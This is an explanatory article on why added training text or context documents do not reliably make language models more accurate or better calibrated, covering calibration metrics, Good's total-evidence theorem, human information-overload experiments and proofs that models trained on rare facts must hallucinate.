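# Why more information does not reliably make language models more accurate or better calibrated

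## How language models take in information, and how accuracy and confidence are measured

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting it one word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them factual questions about subjects such as medicine, law and history. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads just like a right one. Developers can give a model more information by training it on more text, and users or search software can include documents with a question. Both often help, but either can also leave the share of correct answers unchanged, or raise it while raising the model's confidence even more, so that readers have less warning of the remaining errors.

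### Two routes for information

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. (The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In its example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "so long and thanks for", "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77. The model answers questions the same way. A question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* makes "Charles" a likely next word, because the training text contained many questions followed by their answers, and "Charles" then makes "Darwin" likely.

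A model's context is the text it uses to predict its next word. It includes the user's prompt and everything the model has written so far in its reply, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for later words.

A neural network, a large web of simple computing units, turns the context into probabilities. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

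Training is the first way a language model takes in information. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the right word more likely. If many passages attribute *A Room of One's Own* to Virginia Woolf, the weights come to favour her name where the book's author should appear next. The fact is not stored in a separate entry that an engineer could edit. This makes it difficult to correct or update what a model has learned without expensive retraining, as Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*.

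Post-training is all training after pretraining. One form is fine-tuning, in which developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, gives the example of training a general model on a large collection of radiological images. Another form is reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on human preferences or on automatic checks of, for example, mathematical answers. All of these methods change the model's weights.

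The second route adds information to the prompt without changing the weights, as when a user pastes in a contract or a program inserts a news article. As the model reads, it computes a temporary internal state for each token and uses those states in later predictions. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls this state activation memory and calls what the weights hold parametric memory. Information in the prompt is available only while it remains in the context, so the model starts the next conversation without it.

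In retrieval, a search system finds documents that seem relevant to the question and places them in the model's context before it answers. Developers use retrieval to supply recent facts without repeating pretraining. The model's weights still determine how it interprets those documents, so retrieval can improve an answer but does not guarantee a better one. Augenstein points to studies in which models often ignored the context when it conflicted with what they had learned in training.

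### Right answers, wrong answers and no answer

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Abstentions and wrong answers lower accuracy equally, but a wrong answer about a drug dosage can lead a patient to take the wrong dose, while an abstention does not.

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false, or that the material given to the model does not support. A statement can be true but unsupported by that material. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true, but the passage does not support it. Whether it is a hallucination depends on whether the task was to report the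 contents of the passage or the facts about the real world.

Fabrication is the narrower case in which a model invents a specific fact when it has none available, such as a birthplace for a person who does not exist. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a similar case. The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and it gave three different titles, all wrong. The dissertation exists, but the chatbot evidently had no usable record of its title.

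Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. As a result, some published hallucination figures include answers in which the model said it was unsure.

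Kim and colleagues also propose a test for whether a model that answers wrongly lacks the information it needs. They ask the model the same question in different words, under different instructions and with different settings for sampling words, but without hints. If any version produces the right answer, the model could already reach the fact but applied it inconsistently. If every version fails and the model never expresses doubt, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach. The labels settle after about ten rewordings, but another rewording could always produce a correct answer, so the share of errors in the second group is only an upper bound on missing knowledge. Of the 91 papers, 15% concluded that models needed external knowledge, and most of those had not checked whether changing the wording or settings would be enough.

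### Three ways to read confidence

A model's confidence is its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) lists three common ways to obtain this estimate.

One is to read the model's own probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(w_1 \mid x)\times P(w_2 \mid x, w_1)\times \cdots \times P(w_T \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_{T-1})$$

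Here $x$ is the context, and the answer consists of the $T$ tokens $w_1$ to $w_T$. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72. The product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, which gives 0.85 here. The product is also the probability of one particular wording, and a model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same correct answer.

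Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often its answers agree. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) draws ten answers to each question. If seven of the ten match, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. The third way is to have the model state its confidence, as in "I am 80% sure". This works even with commercial models whose internal probabilities the public cannot see, but the stated figure is sensitive to how the request is phrased.

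Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy well while its stated confidence matches it poorly, or the reverse. They also count behaviour such as hedging or refusing as a sign of confidence, since that is what ordinary users see. A finding about one of these measures therefore needs to be tested separately before it is applied to another.

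When confidence is measured also matters, because many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Finlay and colleagues distinguish a model's stated confidence before this reasoning, which estimates its chance of solving the problem at all, from its stated confidence afterwards, which concerns the particular answer it reached. The reasoning becomes part of the model's context, so confidence can rise or fall between the two points without any new outside evidence.

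### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$, a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. For example, 70% of its answers at 0.7 are right, and 90% of those at 0.9. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. It is also separate from accuracy, since a model that is right 30% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated.

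The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy inside each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th group. Zero is the best possible value. The result depends partly on where the evaluator sets the group boundaries, a choice that researchers rarely justify, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense.

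The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the expected score.

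AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, subtracting 0.2 from all of them would leave it unchanged but could make calibration much worse.

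An example shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A states a confidence of 0.7 every time. Model B states 0.9 on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 0.4 on the other 40, of which 16 are right.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 70% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

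Both models are perfectly calibrated. But someone with time to check only 40 of Model B's answers could check the low-confidence ones and find 24 of its 30 errors. Model A has the same confidence in every answer, right or wrong, so its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to check. Finlay and colleagues warn about models that, like Model A, predict their average accuracy for every question, and they report all three measures together.

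The Brier score separates the two models, but it mixes calibration with accuracy, which makes results harder to interpret. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a confidence for each answer. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the Brier score for guessing blindly among four options and stating 25% confidence. This does not by itself show that they were poorly calibrated, because the perfectly calibrated Model A above would also score worse, at 0.21. But a perfectly calibrated model can score no higher than 0.25, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so it was clearly overconfident.

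The same study offers some evidence that accuracy and calibration can differ in practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, answering 82.7% of questions correctly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 as better calibrated, but both models' Brier scores round to 0.103, so that ranking is weak evidence. The human volunteer provides stronger evidence, with a Brier score of 0.105, close to Gemini's, despite answering only 70.5% of questions correctly.

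Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety scores but none for calibration. Most evidence on how added information affects calibration comes from separate experiments.

### The hallucination rate, and an example with 100 questions

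Many tests record no confidence figures at all, only whether the model answered and whether it was right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, use a measure that needs nothing more. Models answer without documents or tools, under an instruction to answer only if confident. A grading model sorts the replies into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstained ($a$). Then

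$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer or answered only in part. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, still uses this definition. Different models lead on its two measures.

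Other tests define hallucination rate differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026) defines it as the share of all responses that are hallucinations. In that test, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave sound descriptions 38.8% of the time, but their hallucination rates were 30.0% and 58.7% because Llama abstained far more often. The AA-Omniscience formula would give rates of 49% and 96% for the same results.

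A single model might be tested on 100 questions, with each answer it gives counted as either right or wrong. At first it gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and it abstains on 50. Its developers then give it more information, by either route, and test it again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | 10 | 35 |
| Abstained | 50 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Share right among questions attempted | 80% | 63% |
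| Hallucination rate | 10/60 = 17% | 35/40 = 88% |

The model now attempts 95 questions instead of 50, and the 45 extra attempts produced 20 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones. Its accuracy has therefore risen by 20 points, which counts as progress on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. But the chance that an answer it gives is wrong has also risen, from 20% to 37%.

The effect on calibration depends on the model's stated confidence. If it stated 0.8 for every answer in both rounds, it was perfectly calibrated in the first, when it got 40 out of 50 right, and 17 points overconfident in the second. If it had lowered its stated confidence to 0.63 in the second round, its calibration error would have stayed near zero, but its hallucination rate would still have been 88%. The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers when it should have declined to answer, which is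 related to overconfidence but not the same.

The hallucination rate can also rise over time when the number of errors does not, because its denominator contains only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and it shrinks as the model learns. If the second round had produced 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions, the rate would have risen from 17% to 25% with no additional errors. The raw counts are therefore needed to judge whether a model with a higher hallucination rate has become less reliable.

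Accuracy and calibration can therefore change in the same direction or in different directions when a model gets more information, and a gain in one is not evidence of a gain in the other. When does added information improve accuracy, when does it improve calibration, and when does it improve neither?

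## Why extra information should help an ideal reasoner, and where that argument fails

In "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational reasoner who looks at free evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who chooses without it. The proof depends on conditions that people and language models often fail to meet.

### Good's proof

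Good was responding to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Ayer imagined a bet on a horse, Eclipse, which has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything else the bettor knows. He asked why the bettor should prefer the second probability if each is correct relative to its own evidence.

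Good answered by comparing the choices that each probability leads to. Suppose a reasoner must pick one of several acts $A_j$, and exactly one of several hypotheses $H_i$ is true. Act $A_j$ is worth $u_{ij}$ if $H_i$ is true. In a quiz, the acts are the possible answers, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected value is the expected accuracy. A reasoner who chooses immediately can expect at best

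$$\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

Now suppose that the reasoner can first make an observation, such as reading a document, with possible results $E_1, E_2, \ldots, E_t$. After result $E_k$, the reasoner replaces each $P(H_i)$ with $P(H_i \mid E_k)$ and picks the act that is best under the new probabilities. Averaged over the possible results, the expected value is

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij} \;=\; \sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i \text{ and } E_k)\,u_{ij}$$

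This can't be lower than the value of choosing immediately:

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i \text{ and } E_k)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i \text{ and } E_k)\,u_{ij} \;=\; \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

On the left, the reasoner may pick a different act for each result, while on the right it must pick one act for all of them. This freedom cannot lower the expected value, because the reasoner could always ignore the result. The two sides are equal only when a single act is best for every possible result, so the evidence would never change the choice.

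The proof also applies to confidence. If a reasoner is choosing which confidence level to state, and lower Brier scores are worth more, free evidence cannot worsen the expected Brier score.

One premise is that making the observation has no drawbacks. But reading takes time and attention, and a document can also interfere with a language model's use of the rest of its context. Another premise is that the observation does not change the facts that decide the outcome.

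The next premise is that the reasoner updates from $P(H_i)$ to $P(H_i \mid E_k)$ by the rules of probability and then chooses the best act.

The last is that the reasoner judges the source correctly. It must know how likely each result is under each hypothesis, which for a document means knowing how often such documents are right. Good's proof uses the reasoner's own probabilities, so it guarantees only that the reasoner will expect to gain. The logician Janina Hosiasson had already distinguished expected from actual gains in 1931. As Torsell explains, one of her arguments assumes that a bettor's probabilities equal the real frequencies of events, and concludes that a bettor with more information would in fact win at least as much. Her other argument drops that assumption and concludes only that the bettor would expect to win at least as much.

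In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. Even when they all hold, the theorem is about averages. A usually reliable document is sometimes wrong, and a perfectly rational reader may then abandon a correct answer.

### A document that is right 80% of the time

A question has two possible answers, A and B. Before reading anything, a reasoner gives A a probability of 0.6. This matches how often A is right, so the reasoner answers A and is right 60% of the time. It then reads a document that names the right answer 80% of the time, whether that answer is A or B.

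The document names A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. When it does, the probability of A rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. When it names B, the probability of B rises to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. In both cases the best choice is the answer the document names, so the reasoner's accuracy rises to 80%. Its average confidence is 0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.73, which is also 0.80.

Another reader starts with the same beliefs but thinks the document is right 99% of the time. This reader also follows the document and is right 80% of the time, but its confidence is about 99.3% when the document names A and 98.5% when it names B, an average of about 99%. Its arithmetic is correct, and its only mistake is to overestimate how reliable the document is.

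If the document names A or B at random, a reader who knows this will ignore it and still be right 60% of the time. The trusting reader will follow it and be right half the time, while remaining about 99% confident.

| Reader and document | Accuracy | Average confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% reliable, reader knows this | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 80% reliable, reader assumes 99% | 80% | 99% | 0.20 |
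| Pure noise, reader knows this | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Pure noise, reader assumes 99% | 50% | 99% | 0.49 |

In the third row, the reader goes from perfect calibration without the document to 19 points of overconfidence with it. The Brier score still improves, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss in calibration. The document helps a reader who only needs to pick A or B, but it may hurt one who has to decide how much to bet or whether to get a second opinion.

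Accuracy falls only if the reader follows a document that is less reliable than its own first guess. If the first guess has a 60% chance of being right and the document has a 55% chance, the reader should keep its first guess. Following the document instead lowers accuracy by five percentage points.

### How language models respond to evidence

By the rules of probability, supporting evidence should raise confidence in a hypothesis, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. Researchers can partly test whether language models update this way. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science, trivia and school mathematics questions, with different kinds of evidence in the context. They measured confidence in three ways, and the figures here are for stated confidence.

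The results for science questions were as follows.

| Evidence in the context | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct passage | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct passage, half the sentences removed | 92.8% | 77.0% | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Correct passage plus sentences that contradict it | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
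| Passage from a different question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| False passage | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |

Correct passages made both models more accurate and less overconfident. Accuracy rose by 17 points for GPT-3.5 and 18.5 points for GPT-4o, more than confidence did. The gain was far larger in mathematics, where the evidence was a worked solution. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.8% to 95.1%, while its confidence rose from 74% to 99.8%.

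Correct passages helped less on trivia questions, which GPT-3.5 already answered well. They raised its accuracy from 84.6% to 87.9% but its confidence from 82.7% to 92.2%, so the model went from slightly underconfident to overconfident.

An ideal reasoner would ignore passages from a different question, but such passages lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on science questions by 14 points. Its confidence fell by about as much, while GPT-4o lost only three points of accuracy. In an illustration from the paper, a passage about flat tyres leads a model to answer "tire" to a question about animal cells, at a confidence of 0.1. The model may do this because it treats any passage as the text it is supposed to answer from.

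False passages lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by about ten points but its confidence by only two. In mathematics, false working raised its confidence from 74% to 93.1% while accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. These results don't show whether the model updated incorrectly or wrongly trusted the false text, because the experiment recorded its confidence in whatever answer it gave. A reader who wrongly trusts a passage will switch to the passage's answer and be confident in it, as the trusting reader above did.

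Kim, Kim and Thorne also varied how reliable the evidence seemed, for example by attributing it to an authoritative source or an anonymous online post, or to a controlled experiment or a casual witness. Both models stated higher confidence when the evidence seemed stronger, so they do respond to signs of reliability. Accuracy and calibration did not always improve. But both versions of the evidence contained the right answer, so there was little reason to expect accuracy to differ, and the test could not show whether the models adjusted their confidence by the right amount. The study used 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

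### What people do with extra information

The term "information overload" comes from research on people. In some of the best-known experiments in that research, researchers gave participants more information in stages and measured their accuracy and confidence at each stage. The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter for intelligence analysts, describes two of these experiments.

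In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists the case file of a relatively normal person, divided into four sections covering successive periods of the person's life. After each section, they answered 25 questions about the person's personality, to which Oskamp knew the answers. Their confidence rose strongly with each section, but their accuracy hardly improved.

Paul Slovic presented the second experiment in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. According to the extract in the blog post *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), he wanted to study "the stresses caused by information overload" and used horse racing because it was a convenient setting. Eight expert handicappers, who predict races for a living or to bet on them, looked at a list of 88 facts about a horse, such as the jockey's record and the number of days since its last race. Each chose the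 five facts he would most want, then the best 10, 20 and 40. They then predicted 40 past races at each of the four levels of information, with the horses' identities hidden.

Collins reports in *Additional information* that handicappers given five facts picked the winner 17% of the time and expected to be right 19% of the time. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have been right 10% of the time. Their average accuracy stayed at 17% with ten facts and with 40, but their confidence rose to 24% and then to over 30%. Individually, three handicappers became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. They also became less consistent, changing more of their rankings when they judged the same race a second time with more facts.

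Accuracy may have stayed flat because the handicappers received the facts they valued most first, so the later ones probably had less to add. With only eight people and 40 races, a small improvement would also have been hard to detect. The rise in confidence is harder to justify, because a well-calibrated handicapper would have recognised that the later facts added little.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found the same pattern in three studies. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) describes one of them, in which people who knew a lot about college football predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams. They began with six performance statistics for each team and received six more at a time, up to 30. The extra information raised accuracy from 63% to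 67%, but it raised confidence from 68% to 79%, so overconfidence grew from 5 percentage points to 12.

Tsai and colleagues suggest that people do not allow for the limits on how much information they can use. The CIA chapter's related explanation is that an analyst's accuracy depends mainly on a few key facts and on how well the analyst understands how they fit together. Other details add almost nothing to accuracy but raise confidence, because so much material seems to support the conclusion. New information can still improve a judgment if it corrects one of the key facts or the analyst's understanding of them.

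More information can make people less overconfident. In an experiment published in 1986, people estimated quantities and gave a range they thought very likely to contain the true value. Those with more information made better estimates and gave wider ranges, so they were less overconfident. *The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013) found that people who gathered more information tended to perform better, but this correlation may arise because careful people both search longer and reason better.

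Advice from a language model is also added information. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and stated how likely they were to be right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 and could revise their own answer and confidence. Some also saw the model's stated confidence, and a control group could revise without seeing any advice. Advice raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but it also made people more overconfident. Participants started out about 4 points overconfident, and seeing the model's answer added 4.2 points. Seeing the model's confidence as well added 7.6 points, without a significant further gain in accuracy.

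These participants were like the reader who takes an 80% reliable document to be 99% reliable. The displayed confidence made this worse because the models were overconfident. All five models that Sun and colleagues tested overestimated their own accuracy, by between 20% and 60% on average. Among participants who had been unsure of their first answers, seeing the model's answer and confidence together raised accuracy by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1. Accuracy and overconfidence hardly changed among participants who had been more confident at the start.

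### Four meanings of "overload"

People use "overload" for several different problems, which break different premises of Good's theorem and need different remedies.

A reader may have more material than they can process well, even if every page is relevant and correct. The argument for extra information then fails because it assumes that processing information takes no effort. Handzic (2001), in *Does More Information Lead to Better Informing?*, found that people with more information available processed it less efficiently and made less accurate decisions as a result. A shorter selection or a good summary could help such a reader. Testing a language model for this kind of overload means changing the length of the context while keeping the useful information the same.

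Even a small amount of irrelevant material can cause trouble. A distractor is a passage in the context that does not help to answer the question, and an ideal reasoner would give it no weight. In *Information Illusion* (2025), Oehler, Horn and Wendt asked 196 business students to forecast the prices of three stocks and gave them a different amount of information about each. For the stock with the most information, this included details such as the number of employees and the location of the headquarters. The students felt that they had more of the relevant information about that stock, but their forecasts for it were no more accurate. Irrelevant or misused details can also lower performance. In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007), sports fans earned less money when they knew the teams' names, yet believed that the names had helped them. The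 remedy in such cases is to remove the distracting detail, however short it is.

Material is **contradictory** when two passages disagree, or when a passage disagrees with what the reader already believes. An ideal reasoner would weigh each source by its reliability. In the earlier example, if one 80% reliable document names A and another, independent one names B, they cancel out and the probability of A returns to 0.6. Removing either document would make the reasoner more confident but no better informed. The CIA chapter notes that contradictory information can lower people's confidence. In the study by Kim, Kim and Thorne, adding contradicting sentences to a correct passage did little to change either model's confidence or accuracy, so on those questions the models were usually right to favour the correct sentences.

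The last problem is **material that lacks the answer**. Researchers call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. A short, relevant and correct passage can still be insufficient, such as a biography that never mentions the birthplace a user has asked about. An ideal reasoner would notice the gap and either abstain or fall back on what it already knew, at its earlier confidence. In the mathematics test by Kim, Kim and Thorne, GPT-3.5 had 66.6% accuracy and 96% confidence when about half the sentences were removed from the worked solutions. The partial solutions were far better than none, but they left the model 29 points overconfident, compared with about 5 points with full solutions. Shortening the context would not fix this, because the model would still need to find the missing steps, work them out or lower its confidence.

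## Facts learned from training text: why more text leaves gaps

Training text has gaps too. It gives Albert Einstein's birthday many times, some people's birthdays only once, perhaps in an obituary, and most people's never. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved that the share of facts appearing exactly once sets a minimum rate of false statements for a model that closely matches its training text. This holds even if everything in that text is true. In 2025, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, they extended the proof to models that answer questions, in the OpenAI paper that also reported the invented dissertation titles.

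Both proofs are about base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, and about arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule. A model can learn from examples how to compare numbers, so there is no statistical reason for it to get 572 < 120,523 wrong. But it can't work out Adam Kalai's birthday from other people's birthdays. When the OpenAI researchers asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

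Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text well, not for producing true statements. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Real text contains many sentences like this, so a model that predicts well assigns them some probability. But if the model makes one up, it will almost certainly be false.

### Why generating is harder than judging

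The OpenAI proof starts with the task of recognising valid statements, which is easier than writing them. It assumes that every plausible statement is either valid or an error, and that the training text contains only valid ones. The task is to label statements in a test set, half of which are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text and half of which are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to do this. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, a statement is labelled valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and an error otherwise.

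Let $A$ be the set of statements that the model labels valid, $p$ the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ the distribution of the text that the model generates. The model can reject valid statements or accept errors. Each type of statement makes up half the test, so twice the share of wrong labels is

$$2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}} = p(\text{not } A) + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}$$

The first term is the share of valid text that the model rejects, and the second is the share of possible errors that it accepts.

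Both kinds of mistake imply that the model generates errors. It gives each accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$, so it generates accepted errors with a total probability of at least $|E \cap A|/|E|$. The rejected statements make up a share $p(\text{not } A)$ of the training text. If the model's own text matches that share to within a difference $\delta$, it generates rejected statements with a probability of at least $p(\text{not } A) - \delta$. Some of these may be valid. But there are only $|V|$ valid statements, and each rejected one has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they account for at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest are errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound:

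$$\mathrm{err} = \hat p(E) \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

If the last two terms are small, a model that does no better than a coin flip on the test must generate errors almost every time.

The term $\delta$ measures a different kind of miscalibration from the one discussed so far. It compares the model's text with its training text at a single threshold, whereas the earlier kind compares the model's confidence in an answer with its chance of being right. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities would improve its predictions, and the training algorithm searches for such improvements.

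### Birthdays that appear only once

Ignoring leap years, a birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones: the right date and "I don't know". The term $|V|/|E|$ is therefore 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, the model has no basis for preferring the right date to the others.

I. J. Good published a method in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, that can estimate how often such people come up. If one statement is removed at random from the training text, its fact is missing from the remaining text only if it appeared exactly once. The chance that the next statement from the same source contains a new fact is therefore about equal to the share of statements whose fact appears only once. If that share is 20% for statements about birthdays, about 20% of further birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training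 text. A model that guesses dates for them will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

For arbitrary facts, the OpenAI paper proves that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the once-seen share, $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With $s$ at 20% and a billion examples about birthdays, the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point, so the minimum error rate is about 19% minus $\delta$. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90 percentage points, so the bound is useless. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to $s$, so the bound is nearly exact for large corpora.

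The proof assumes that all the training text is true and that each fact has only one wording. Relaxing either assumption would probably raise the error rate. It also assumes that the right answers are random, which matters more in practice. Many real facts are partly predictable, since a person's name, for example, can hint at their nationality, and on such facts a model can do better than the bound suggests.

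### Doubling a small corpus

Suppose a corpus consists of 1,000 statements, each giving one person's birthday. On average, 500 are about 50 celebrities, 300 about 300 local figures and 200 about 20,000 private individuals, with everyone in a group equally likely to appear. The developers then add another 1,000 statements from the same source. The expected counts are:

| Birthdays that appear exactly once | 1,000 statements | 2,000 statements |
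|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 0 | 0 |
| Local figures | 110 | 81 |
| Private individuals | 198 | 392 |
| Total | 308 | 473 |
| Share of all statements | 31% | 24% |

About 72 of the original 308 once-seen birthdays appear again in the added text and become familiar. But 237 other birthdays appear there for the first time, and only once. The number of once-seen birthdays therefore rises to about 473, even though their share falls.

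The extra text lowers the minimum error rate from about 31% to 24% when questions come up as often as their subjects do in the text. On any fixed set of questions, a model that retains everything in its training text can only improve as text is added. In this example, it would give the correct birthdays for 190 of the 300 local figures after the first 1,000 statements and 259 after 2,000. For the 20,000 private individuals, the number would nearly double, from 199 to 396, but that is still only 2% of them.

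The share of facts that appear only once may fall more slowly in real text. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which leaves more facts with a single mention. The share can rise if the added text comes from a source with many rare facts, such as local obituaries.

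Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, trained on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the once-seen share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false increased from about 0 to about 50%. The false share did not reach 100%, partly because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

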